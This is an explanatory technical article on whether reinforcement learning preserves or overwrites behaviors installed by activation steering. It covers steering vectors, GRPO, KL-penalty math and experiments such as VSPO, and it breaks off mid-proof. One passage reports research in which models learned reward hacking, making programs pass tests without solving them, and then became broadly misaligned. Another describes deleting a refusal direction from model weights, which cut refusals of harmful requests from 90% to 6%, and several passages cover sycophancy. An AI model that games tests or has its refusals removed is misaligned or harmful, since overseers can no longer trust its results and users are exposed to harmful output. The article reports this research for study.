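# Does reinforcement learning preserve or overwrite a behavior installed by activation steering?

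## Activation steering, reinforcement learning, and four ways to combine them

Activation steering and reinforcement learning are two ways to change how a language model behaves after its main training. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each piece of text. A developer adds a fixed vector to them while the model runs, which shifts its answers toward some trait, such as a more technical style of explanation. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, the stored parameters used to compute those activations. The model answers questions, a scoring rule grades the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

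A developer can use activation steering and RL on the same model, but it isn't obvious what happens to the steered behavior as the weights change. RL could leave the behavior alone, strengthen it or remove it. It could also leave a trace of the vector in the network while the behavior comes to depend on something else. Much depends on whether the vector is on during training and whether it stays on afterwards, which the phrase "a steered model" leaves unspecified.

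### How a steering vector works

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps as a stream in which each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The network then decodes the last vector into probabilities for the next token. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the sum, all later layers can read whatever a developer puts in partway through, so the stream is a convenient place to steer.

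To find a useful vector, one compares activations on text that shows the trait with activations on text that doesn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, wanted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to explain its reasoning the way an expert would to another expert. They had the model answer a set of questions. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewrote each answer twice: once in formal notation with the routine steps left out, and once in short sentences for a reader with little background. They ran 200 such pairs back through the small model and recorded its activations. The steering vector at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

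v = (mean activation on the expert versions) − (mean activation on the elementary versions)

Both versions of a pair answer the same question, so the subject matter largely cancels and the difference in style remains. Zhang and colleagues kept the layer with the strongest direction and rescaled the vector to a standard length. Steering is then one addition, made at that layer as the model writes:

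h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at that layer and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model toward expert explanations, and a negative α pushes it toward elementary ones. The running example is a model steered this way toward expert style.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 different behaviors and found that as the steering strength α increases, the trait typically grows, peaks at a modest value of α and then declines, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance, against roughly 80 for answers from models prompted to show the behavior. Steering did slightly better than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far worse for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). RL that rewards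 correct answers will tend to counteract the loss of coherence and relevance, and could weaken the behavior too.

### One pass of reinforcement learning

In RL the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to an older method, PPO, that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second network, as PPO does, to estimate how good an answer ought to be.

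One pass goes as follows. The policy produces a group of answers, or rollouts, to a question: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the later reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then converts each reward r into an advantage A, a measure of how the rollout did relative to its group:

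A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The optimizer changes the weights to make the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update. The slightly changed policy then samples again. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

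In this basic form, a single advantage applies to the whole answer. If the correct answer happens to be in expert style, the update makes both its reasoning and its style more likely, even though the reward does not measure style.

Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. DAPO, a prominent variant of GRPO, drops the penalty, as *ARMOR* (2026) notes. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, came out of work that found biases in dividing by the standard deviation, according to *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026). A reader therefore can't tell from "GRPO" in a paper's title whether a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point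 or, if one did, whether that starting point was the steered or the unsteered model.

### What it means to install a behavior

Developers usually steer with a hook, which is code that alters activations while the model runs but doesn't change its weights. Removing the hook before any training restores the original model. A behavior that exists only through a hook isn't in the weights, so there is nothing there yet for RL to preserve or overwrite.

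The same vector can also go into the weights. Many layers compute Wh + b, where the matrix W multiplies the input and the bias b is a constant added to the result. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

which is the same layer with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to treat steering and ordinary fine-tuning as members of one family: steering changes only b, while fine-tuning can change W as well. Li and colleagues put the idea into practice. Their method shifts selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), but the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer. They stored that vector as a bias and released an edited LLaMA 2 model that needs no hook.

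Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, where they write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". Their derivation is correct for weight matrices, because a matrix turns a zero input into a zero output, so no edit to W can add the same vector whatever the input. A bias can add that vector, but Llama-style models have no biases in the relevant layers, so the developer has to add the parameter before setting its value.

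The equivalence has limits. A bias acts at every token position, whereas a hook can be set to act only on the tokens that the model generates. Two offsets with the same effect in a finished model can also behave differently once an optimizer starts changing them. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) derives the gradients, which determine the direction in which each parameter is updated. A vector in the residual stream receives the gradient directly and can move in any direction, while a bias inside a layer receives it only through the layer's later operations, which can rule out some directions.

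Glass and colleagues use a different method to write steering into the weight matrices. They replace a matrix W with W − a·ddᵀW, where d is a direction of length one. This weakens the layer's output along d, and removes it entirely when a = 1. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the output along d instead. Unlike a constant offset, this amplification scales what is already present, so it can't create a behavior that the model shows no trace of.

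### Four arrangements

A developer who wants both steering and RL has to decide where the vector sits at each stage. There are four main possibilities.

| Arrangement | While sampling rollouts | While computing the update | In use, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rollout-only steering | on | off | off |
| 2. Training-only steering | on | on | off |
| 3. Always-on steering | on | on | on |
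| 4. Behavior written in beforehand | no hook; the weights carry it | no hook; RL may change those weights | no hook |

Zhang and colleagues use rollout-only steering. They apply the vector, at strengths from −0.3 to 0.3, while the model samples answers, and turn it off when the optimizer computes how likely each answer was. The update therefore makes the unsteered model more likely to write what the steered one wrote. Because the unsteered model starts without the expert style, this setup tests whether the weights learn the style from the steered answers, rather than whether an existing style survives training.

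Training-only steering applies the vector during training and removes it afterward, so the weights adapt to a vector that is no longer there. If the vector supplies expert style at every step, training puts little pressure on the weights to learn that style. Preventative steering uses this effect to keep unwanted traits out of the model, but the effect would be a drawback for a trait the developer wants to keep.

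With always-on steering, the behavior depends less on what the weights learn, because the vector is still applied at the end of training. RL could still adjust the weights until they cancel the vector's effect, or until the model works properly only with the vector applied.

The closest published experiments reverse this arrangement, freezing the weights and using RL to train the vectors. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer with rewards for correct math answers. This raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school word problems from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all the weights, though in other pairings of model and dataset the vectors fell up to seven points short. *Label-free steering* (2026) similarly trains vectors, with about 100,000 parameters in total, but treats the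 majority vote among the model's own answers as correct. It adds the vectors identically in training and evaluation. Neither experiment tests whether a fixed vector's effect survives RL. But they do show that constant offsets can produce much of the improvement RL gives in math, which makes it at least plausible that weight updates could learn to imitate or cancel such an offset.

When the behavior is in the weights before RL begins, RL starts from an ordinary model that already explains things like an expert. The developer may have installed the style with a bias, a matrix edit like those Glass and colleagues use, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. "Preserve or overwrite" has its clearest meaning in this arrangement.

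### Four outcomes

We can test the expert-style model after RL with any hook switched off. If it still explains like an expert about as often as it did under steering, RL preserved the behavior. If the style has become stronger, or harder to train or steer away, the behavior is entrenched. If the model explains like an expert only about as often as it did before steering, or less often, RL has overwritten the behavior. For always-on steering, we would measure both with the vector on, to see how the product behaves, and with it off, to see what the weights have learned.

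Glass and colleagues have a convenient score for this. They divide the part of the effect that remains after training by the whole effect of steering:

P = (before steering − after training) / (before steering − under steering)

A P of 1 means full preservation, 0 a complete return to the original behavior, and anything above 1 a stronger effect. In a test on brevity, steering shortened the answers of five models from an average of 108 tokens to 61. After RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network trained on people's preferences supplies the reward, the average was 59, which gives a P of 1.03. The same RL shortened unsteered models' answers only to 96 tokens, so the training alone doesn't explain the short answers. P is harder to interpret when steering had little effect to begin with. Qwen3-14B was already terse, so after SFT a change of ten tokens lowered its P to 0.29.

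For expert style, the nearest available figures come from a baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments that installed the style through SFT on a stronger model's answers, not with a vector. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, SFT raised the expertise score from 26.3 to 45.0. GRPO then lowered it to 29.1 while accuracy rose from 66.3% to 71.6%, giving a P of about 0.15, which is close to overwritten. On the MATH benchmark, the same recipe took the expertise score from 26.5 to 43.1 and then to 38.1, a P of about 0.70, so most of the style was kept.

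The remaining outcome, bypassed, means that the direction is still present in the network but the behavior no longer depends on it. A behavior can therefore be both preserved and bypassed. For example, the model might still write for experts even though subtracting v no longer makes its explanations simpler.

Glass and colleagues found something close to a bypass when they steered against refusal. Deleting the refusal direction from the weights cut the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 90% to 6%. SFT on a general dataset, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, raised that share to 61%, but the weights regained only about 1% of their lost strength along the deleted direction. The models were therefore refusing by some other route, and anyone who inspected only the edit would have concluded that the steering was intact. This is only an analogy for RL, because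 the reversal appeared under SFT, while refusal barely returned under RLHF. Glass and colleagues also didn't trace the new route or steer the retrained models again to see whether the old direction still affected refusal.

Zhang and colleagues applied the original expert-style vector to checkpoints saved at successive stages of RL, and the steered answers scored higher for expertise as training went on. They conclude that the vector's direction stayed aligned with the changing model. That may well be so, but the unsteered model was also learning to write for experts during training, so the steered scores could have risen even if the vector's own contribution had shrunk.

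## What reward and the KL penalty do to a behavior already present

Suppose the expert style is in the model's weights when RL begins and appears in 60% of its answers. The reward is again 1 or 0, based only on the final answer. For idealized RL, where training continues until no better policy exists, simple algebra shows that the final share of expert answers depends on how common the style is in the reference policy and on whether expert answers are correct more often than other answers. The reference policy isn't always the model that RL starts from.

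### The optimum and the odds rule

For each prompt, RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, the average runs over the policy's own answers, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a standard rearrangement of this expression:

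E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. The term β · log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π\*. This policy is the reference with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), so an answer that the reference never gives still has a probability of zero.

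To see what happens to a behavior b, add up π\* over all the answers that show b, do the same for those that don't, and divide. Z cancels:

odds of b under π\* = odds of b under π_ref × E[exp(r/β) | b] / E[exp(r/β) | not b]

Both averages are over the reference policy's answers. The odds of a behavior are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5.

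Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In their version, the change in the behavior's probability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its rate in the reference model. Optimization can therefore amplify or dampen a tendency the reference model already has, but it can't create one, and it has little effect on a behavior the reference model shows almost always or almost never.

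### A worked example

With β = 0.5, a correct answer gets a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and a wrong answer gets a weight of 1. If half of the expert-style answers are correct, their average weight is 4.19. If 40% of the plainer answers are correct, their average weight is 3.56. The odds of expert style rise by a factor of 4.19/3.56, or 1.18, from 1.5 to 1.77. The share of expert answers rises from 60% to about 64%.

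| Correct with expert style | Correct without it | Odds multiplied by | Share if the reference has 60% | Share if the reference has 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.18 | 64% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.39 | 37% | 2% |

A style that doesn't affect success stays as common as it was, and one that helps a little becomes a little more common. Even when expert-style answers are correct only a fifth as often as other answers, they still make up more than a third of the final answers.

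The last column shows that, with the same reward and penalty, the choice of reference policy can determine whether the optimum preserves or overwrites the style. A developer who has written the style into the weights might use the unsteered model as the reference, perhaps because the training code loads it by default. If 5% of that model's answers are in expert style, the optimum has about 6%, even though the style helps and the model used it in 60% of its answers when RL began. The starting rate doesn't affect the optimum because the starting model doesn't appear in the formula.

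Rewards in RLHF can take many values, so comparing the average rewards of two behaviors reliably predicts which will become more common only when the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near the reference. Suppose 60% of the reference policy's answers are expert answers, which earn 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2, while plain answers always earn 0.5. With a penalty coefficient β of 2, the share of expert answers falls to 58%, as the averages suggest. With β = 0.5, it rises to 78%, because the exponential weighting of rewards favors the rare high scores. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample for sycophancy.

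### When the penalty is very small

As β approaches zero, the weight on a correct answer grows without limit relative to the weight on a wrong one. The optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which is the distribution obtained by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all the policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

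The odds of the expert style are now multiplied by the ratio of the two success rates. If expert answers succeed 50% of the time and other answers 40%, the expert share rises from 60% to 65%. If the rates are 10% and 50%, it falls from 60% to 23%. The style disappears completely from the answers to a given prompt only if every answer in that style is wrong.

The coefficients developers use are already very close to this limit. At *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, a correct answer has about 70 billion times the weight of a wrong one. So the penalty barely limits how much reward the optimal policy earns, and mainly selects the policy nearest the reference among those that are always correct. Replacing the reference during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, has little effect on this. If each stage ran to its optimum, two stages would have the same effect as one stage with half the β.

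Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't favor any one of the policies that always answer correctly. They all earn the maximum reward, whether they write for experts in all of their answers or in none. Where a real run ends up then depends on the path the optimizer takes.

### How training departs from the optimum

A simple model of one update has a single adjustable score z that determines the probability p of expert style, through p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is a softmax over two options. The expected gradient of the reward with respect to z is

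p(1 − p)(R_b − R_not-b)

where R_b and R_not-b are the average rewards with and without the behavior. If the style makes no difference to success, the gradient is zero. If expert answers succeed 50% of the time and others 40%, it is 0.024 when p is 60%, but only about 0.005 when p is 5%. A helpful behavior that the model rarely shows therefore grows slowly at first.

A KL penalty adds a term that pulls p back toward its value in the reference:

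−β · p(1 − p) · (log-odds of b now − log-odds of b in the reference)

Suppose the model uses the style in 60% of its responses and an unsteered reference uses it in 5%. A KL penalty with a β of 0.04 then pushes against the style as hard as the reward would if responses in that style succeeded 13 percentage points less often. With the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, the equivalent gap is 0.3 points. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty and halves both figures when half the answers are correct. A weak penalty toward an unsteered reference may therefore do little damage in a short run, although in theory the optimum is just as bad.

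In the simple model, a small advantage in success rate can have a large effect if training can change how often the model uses each style but not how often it is right within a style. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the expert style by exp((R_b − R_not-b)/β). With success rates of 50% and 40% and a β of 0.04, the expert share would rise to 95%, compared with 65% at the unrestricted optimum. The unrestricted share is lower because the model also learns to answer correctly in both styles, which removes the expert style's advantage. A real model presumably falls somewhere in between. If it can change its style more easily than it can improve its math, early training could entrench or overwrite the style much more than the unrestricted optimum implies.

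For a behavior with no effect on success, the expected gradient is zero, but each update estimates that gradient from a limited number of rollouts. If the correct answers in a batch happen to be mostly in expert style, the update makes that style more likely, and a batch whose correct answers are mostly plain has the opposite effect. These errors average out to zero across many runs, but within a single run they accumulate like a random walk. A KL penalty toward the steered model would pull the style back, though weakly. If the style's frequency has drifted by chance from 60% to 80%, a penalty with β = 0.04 pulls it back about as strongly as a 4-point difference in success rate between the two styles would.

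Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyze a simplified classifier in which several outputs express the same answer in different styles, such as "4" and "four". They prove that if the model starts with no preference among the styles, RL with exact gradients never creates one. SFT to imitate a teacher that favors one style does create a preference, which under some conditions causes wrong answers on an earlier task. With finitely many samples, the model can also drift at random under either method, but their bound on this drift is smaller for RL.

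A steered model, however, starts with a preference, which their update rule can strengthen. The rule changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose 60% of answers are in the expert style and 40% in the plain style, and half of each are correct. Correct expert answers then make up 30% of the total and correct plain answers 20%. Both earn the same reward, 0.5 above the average, but the update raises the expert answer's score by 0.15 and the plain answer's by only 0.10 because the expert answer is more common. As the wrong answers disappear, the expert share ends up above 60%.

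By the same arithmetic, a style that starts at 5% becomes rarer. This is a tendency of plain policy gradients in a very simple model, and it may not hold for language models. But it shows that a style's frequency can change even when the reward ignores style. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that if each step comes close to completely fitting the current policy's successful answers, policy gradients converge to the successful policy nearest the starting point. That would rule out this kind of amplification, but ordinary small steps don't fit those answers so closely. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about which policies the model can represent.

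Rare behaviors face a further problem, because RL can only reinforce what the model samples. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed sets of problems with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. For each test problem, they compared the final success rate with the best rate at any earlier checkpoint. With Qwen3-8B-Base on competition math, success rates rose by an average of 28.2 points from the start of training to each problem's best checkpoint, but the final model had lost 17.5 of those points. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B stopped producing correct answers to problems it had solved earlier. Groups of sampled answers that included both right and wrong ones became so rare that learning stalled at 31.8% accuracy. Mixing earlier successful answers back into training raised accuracy to 58.6%.

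To separate the effect of changing data from other features of RL, they also collected the successful rollouts from RL runs and trained fresh copies of the models on them with SFT. In all six combinations of model and task, copies that saw the rollouts in their original order forgot more than copies that saw them shuffled. These experiments measured forgetting of solutions to problems rather than styles, but even a useful steered behavior could disappear in the same way if it became too rare to appear in the rollouts. A KL penalty helped only on some tasks. On coding, where the original model could already solve nearly everything it would ever solve given 64 attempts, models trained with the penalty could still solve most of those problems. On math, models forgot more with the penalty than when they replayed old successes.

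Finally, a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, rather than a separate score for each behavior on each prompt. An update that improves its algebra can therefore change how it explains history, even though no reward applies there. The extent of these side effects depends partly on which weights RL changes, but one can also measure it from the model's outputs.

### How far RL drifts from its starting point

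Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct dozens of times with different settings to compare RL with SFT on math, science questions and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part.

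The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) for both SFT and RL. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. So RL's advantage seems to come from ending up close to the original model, which it does because it trains on the model's own answers. A version of RL that trained only on correct answers, with no negative updates, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

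Chen and colleagues also found that models forget less with RL than with SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and tested them on the other tasks, a math benchmark and two safety benchmarks. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the arithmetic game, SFT raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly improved the average on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty isn't the main reason that models forget less with RL.

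But they found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across models, methods and datasets the correlation was 0.52, and more KL did not always mean more forgetting. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own filtered answers gave a KL of 3.0 and a 14.0-point drop on other tasks. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a higher KL of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. GRPO had the lowest KL, at 0.4, and the smallest drop, at 0.5 points. In these results, KL separates RL from SFT well but doesn't reliably rank the two kinds of SFT.

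These findings are encouraging for a behavior written into the weights before RL, because the behavior is part of the starting policy and RL tends to stay near that policy even without a penalty. But style can change a lot while the KL stays small. Reducing expert answers from 60% to 5% requires a KL of only about 1.1 on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues report KL values for GRPO on two small models and three tasks, and five of the six exceed that, ranging from 1.5 to 70.6. If those values are totals over whole answers, as they seem to be, most of these RL runs moved far enough to overwrite a style completely. We can't tell from accuracy on other benchmarks whether they would have done so.

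*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring a behavior. It reports on models fine-tuned on grade-school math with a wide range of settings. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as their KL divergence from the original model grew, though they fell less in larger models.

### Counterexamples from 2026

Two studies of models that process both images and text found much more forgetting under RL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests used old or narrow datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining and could therefore retain more easily. They chose five recent tasks, such as navigation and medical questions, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on one after another. With GRPO, average accuracy was 59.3% right after training on each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence.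 With a KL penalty, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty helped in that case, but across the three model sizes it lowered accuracy on new tasks and did not consistently improve final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO computes the KL penalty on prompts from the current task, but forgetting depends on how the model's answers change on prompts from earlier tasks. The penalty limits those changes only if the two kinds of prompts are similar enough. A penalty computed on math problems may therefore preserve the expert style in math answers but do little to preserve it in history answers, even if the steered model is the reference.

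In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found large losses after training on one task. Qwen3-VL-2B reached 99.8% accuracy on questions from medical textbooks, while its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by 67% relative to the original model. The average across benchmarks changed little because other scores improved. With a KL penalty, the worst loss in the same setting was still 36%. The trained models kept writing fluent, well-organized reasoning, but it no longer matched the picture. They counted objects that weren't there or stopped checking their answers. Four text-only models forgot far less, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a model like the expert-style Qwen3-4B. Even so, a stable average doesn't show that a steered behavior survived, so a developer needs to measure that behavior directly, on prompts outside the training task.

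### Traits that RL moves without rewarding them

If a trait happens to be more common in the answers that RL reinforces, it will spread even though the reward never measures it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

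Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the answers that become more likely also have more of the trait. The remaining term covers changes in s for a fixed answer. It is zero for any trait one can judge from the text alone, since an expert-style answer is expert-style whichever checkpoint wrote it. It may be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, such as the projection onto a steering vector.

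The odds rule describes the end of an idealized run, while the Price equation applies to every update, whatever caused it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded answers only for their quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, traits that correlated negatively became less common, and traits that no answer had could not appear.

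They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with different wrong hints and checked how far its answers followed them. This tendency changed during training, and the sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. The match is partly expected, because the equation is an identity and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. The equation can therefore account for a change in sycophancy but can't forecast one before training. The useful finding is that rewarding correct arithmetic changed how the model responds to wrong suggestions.

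Whether such a trait rises or falls depends on what the reward favors. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes GRPO runs with scoring rubrics built around 20 randomly chosen values, each emphasized in one run and suppressed in another. Under a neutral rubric, the model agreed inappropriately with users 37.9% of the time. Emphasizing "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it did, while the reverse was true for "clinical precision." In a separate set of values, chosen for their strong link to sycophancy, 19 of the 20 emphasized versions ended above the neutral rate. Some of these rubrics may reward or penalize agreement indirectly. Similarly, a rubric for "clarity" that favors simple wording could work against the expert style without mentioning it.

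A more serious case is misalignment that emerges from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Researchers at Anthropic found that when models learned to do this in coding environments from the company's own RL training, they also became misaligned in a broad range of other evaluations. The reward didn't directly favor misaligned behavior in those other settings.

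Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for this, and it could be part of the explanation if the hacking answers already had something in common with misaligned ones. But the Price equation doesn't explain why an update based on coding answers would make different answers more likely on unrelated prompts. That effect has to come from how the network generalizes, through weights and internal features that the two kinds of prompts share.

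The Anthropic research also tested inoculation prompting, in which a prompt during RL described exploiting the scoring as acceptable. The model still learned to hack but generalized differently outside the training tasks. So two runs can reinforce much the same behavior on the training prompts and have different effects elsewhere. For the expert-style model, checking style on the math problems used in RL would not reveal whether the style had changed in its other answers.

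## Steering only the sampled answers and training the unsteered model

Rollout-only steering applies the vector only while the model samples answers. This gives RL more examples of a behavior that would otherwise be too rare for RL to reinforce quickly. The finished model runs without the vector, so whatever remains of the behavior must be in the weights.

The two main methods differ in what they reward. Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues used for expert style, gives a bonus for steering toward the behavior. Activation-Space Exploration (ASE) uses steering to get more varied answers and rewards only the correct ones. Both raise accuracy, but only VSPO is meant to leave a chosen behavior in the model.

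### What steered sampling changes

In the simple model of one update, the score behind expert style has an expected gradient of p(1 − p)(R_b − R_not-b) when the model samples without steering. Now suppose steering raises the share of expert answers among the rollouts from p to q, while the optimizer still adjusts the unsteered model. The gradient becomes

q(1 − q)(R_b − R_not-b)

To see why, measure each answer's reward against the group mean. Expert answers then have an average advantage of (1 − q)(R_b − R_not-b) and plain answers one of −q(R_b − R_not-b). An expert answer moves the score by its advantage times (1 − p), and a plain answer by its advantage times −p. Adding these up in the proportions q and 1 − q makes p cancel. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and it assumes that steering changes how often each style appears but not how good the answers in each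 style are.)

If the steered style succeeds 50% of the time, the alternative succeeds 40% of the time, and the model starts out using the steered style in 5% of its answers, then steering the sampled answers so that half use the style raises the gradient from about 0.005 to 0.025. The style then grows about five times as fast. But if both styles are correct equally often, the gradient is zero whatever the mix. Steered sampling can therefore speed up the learning of a useful behavior, but a developer who wants a behavior that doesn't affect correctness has to reward it.

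### How VSPO works

VSPO begins with the vector built from 200 pairs of expert and elementary rewrites. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if both versions reached the right answer and a judge model scored their styles as clearly different. More pairs would have helped little, since the vector's effect on expertise leveled off after the first 100 to 150. They then scaled the vector so that a strength of 1 would move answers roughly to the end of the observed range of style scores. The vector stays fixed throughout RL.

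For each prompt, the model writes one answer at each of several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer gets the reward

r_g = r0 + α · β_g

Here r0 is the task reward, such as 1 for a correct answer. β_g is the steering strength used for answer g, not a KL coefficient, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus depends only on the steering strength. No judge model checks the answer's style during training, so an answer sampled at strength 0.3 gets the full bonus even if it lacks the style. This saves a call to a large model for every rollout, but it works only if the vector reliably produces the style.

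With α = 1, the five answers get these advantages:

| Steering strength | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five correct, or all five wrong | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Only the answer at 0.3 wrong | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.20 | −1.71 |

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. VSPO still pushes the model toward expert style in these groups, so on problems the model never solves, it reinforces wrong answers written in expert style. The strength of this push doesn't depend on α, which sets the size of the style bonus, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and that shrinks in proportion to the bonus. The size of α matters only in groups with both correct and wrong answers, where a large enough bonus could outweigh correctness.

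The optimizer then computes the probability of every token with the vector off, both for the model that sampled the answers and for the model it is updating. It treats the steered answers as if the unsteered model had written them. When all five answers are correct, the first update amounts to supervised training toward the positively steered answers and away from the negatively steered ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe VSPO as self-distillation, in which the model learns from a modified version of itself.

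The bonus also doesn't shrink as the model becomes more expert. A judge's score has a maximum, but an answer sampled at a steering strength of 0.3 always gets a larger bonus than one sampled at −0.3. The push toward the style stops only when steering no longer changes the answers, or when correctness or the KL penalty counteracts it.

### The condition under which VSPO should beat reward shaping

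The obvious alternative is reward shaping, which samples answers without steering and adds a judge's style score to the reward. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods in a bandit, a simplified problem in which the policy picks one of a fixed set of answers. Each answer i has a task reward x(i) and a behavior score y(i), and the combined reward is x(i) + αy(i). The target answer i\* has the highest task reward among the answers with the highest behavior score. Steering turns the policy π into two versions, π⁺ and π⁻, whose average is π.

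The proof needs a measure of how strongly steering favors an answer:

ρ(i) = (π⁺(i) − π⁻(i)) / (π⁺(i) + π⁻(i))

This runs from −1, for an answer that only negative steering produces, to 1, for one that only positive steering produces. Let δ be the difference in average combined reward between the two steered versions, δ_y the difference in their average behavior score, and G the number of rollouts. At every step, and for every answer i other than the target, the proof assumes that

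δ · (ρ(i\*) − ρ(i)) / 2G ≥ γ

δ_y · (ρ(i\*) − ρ(i)) ≥ 2(y(i\*) − y(i))

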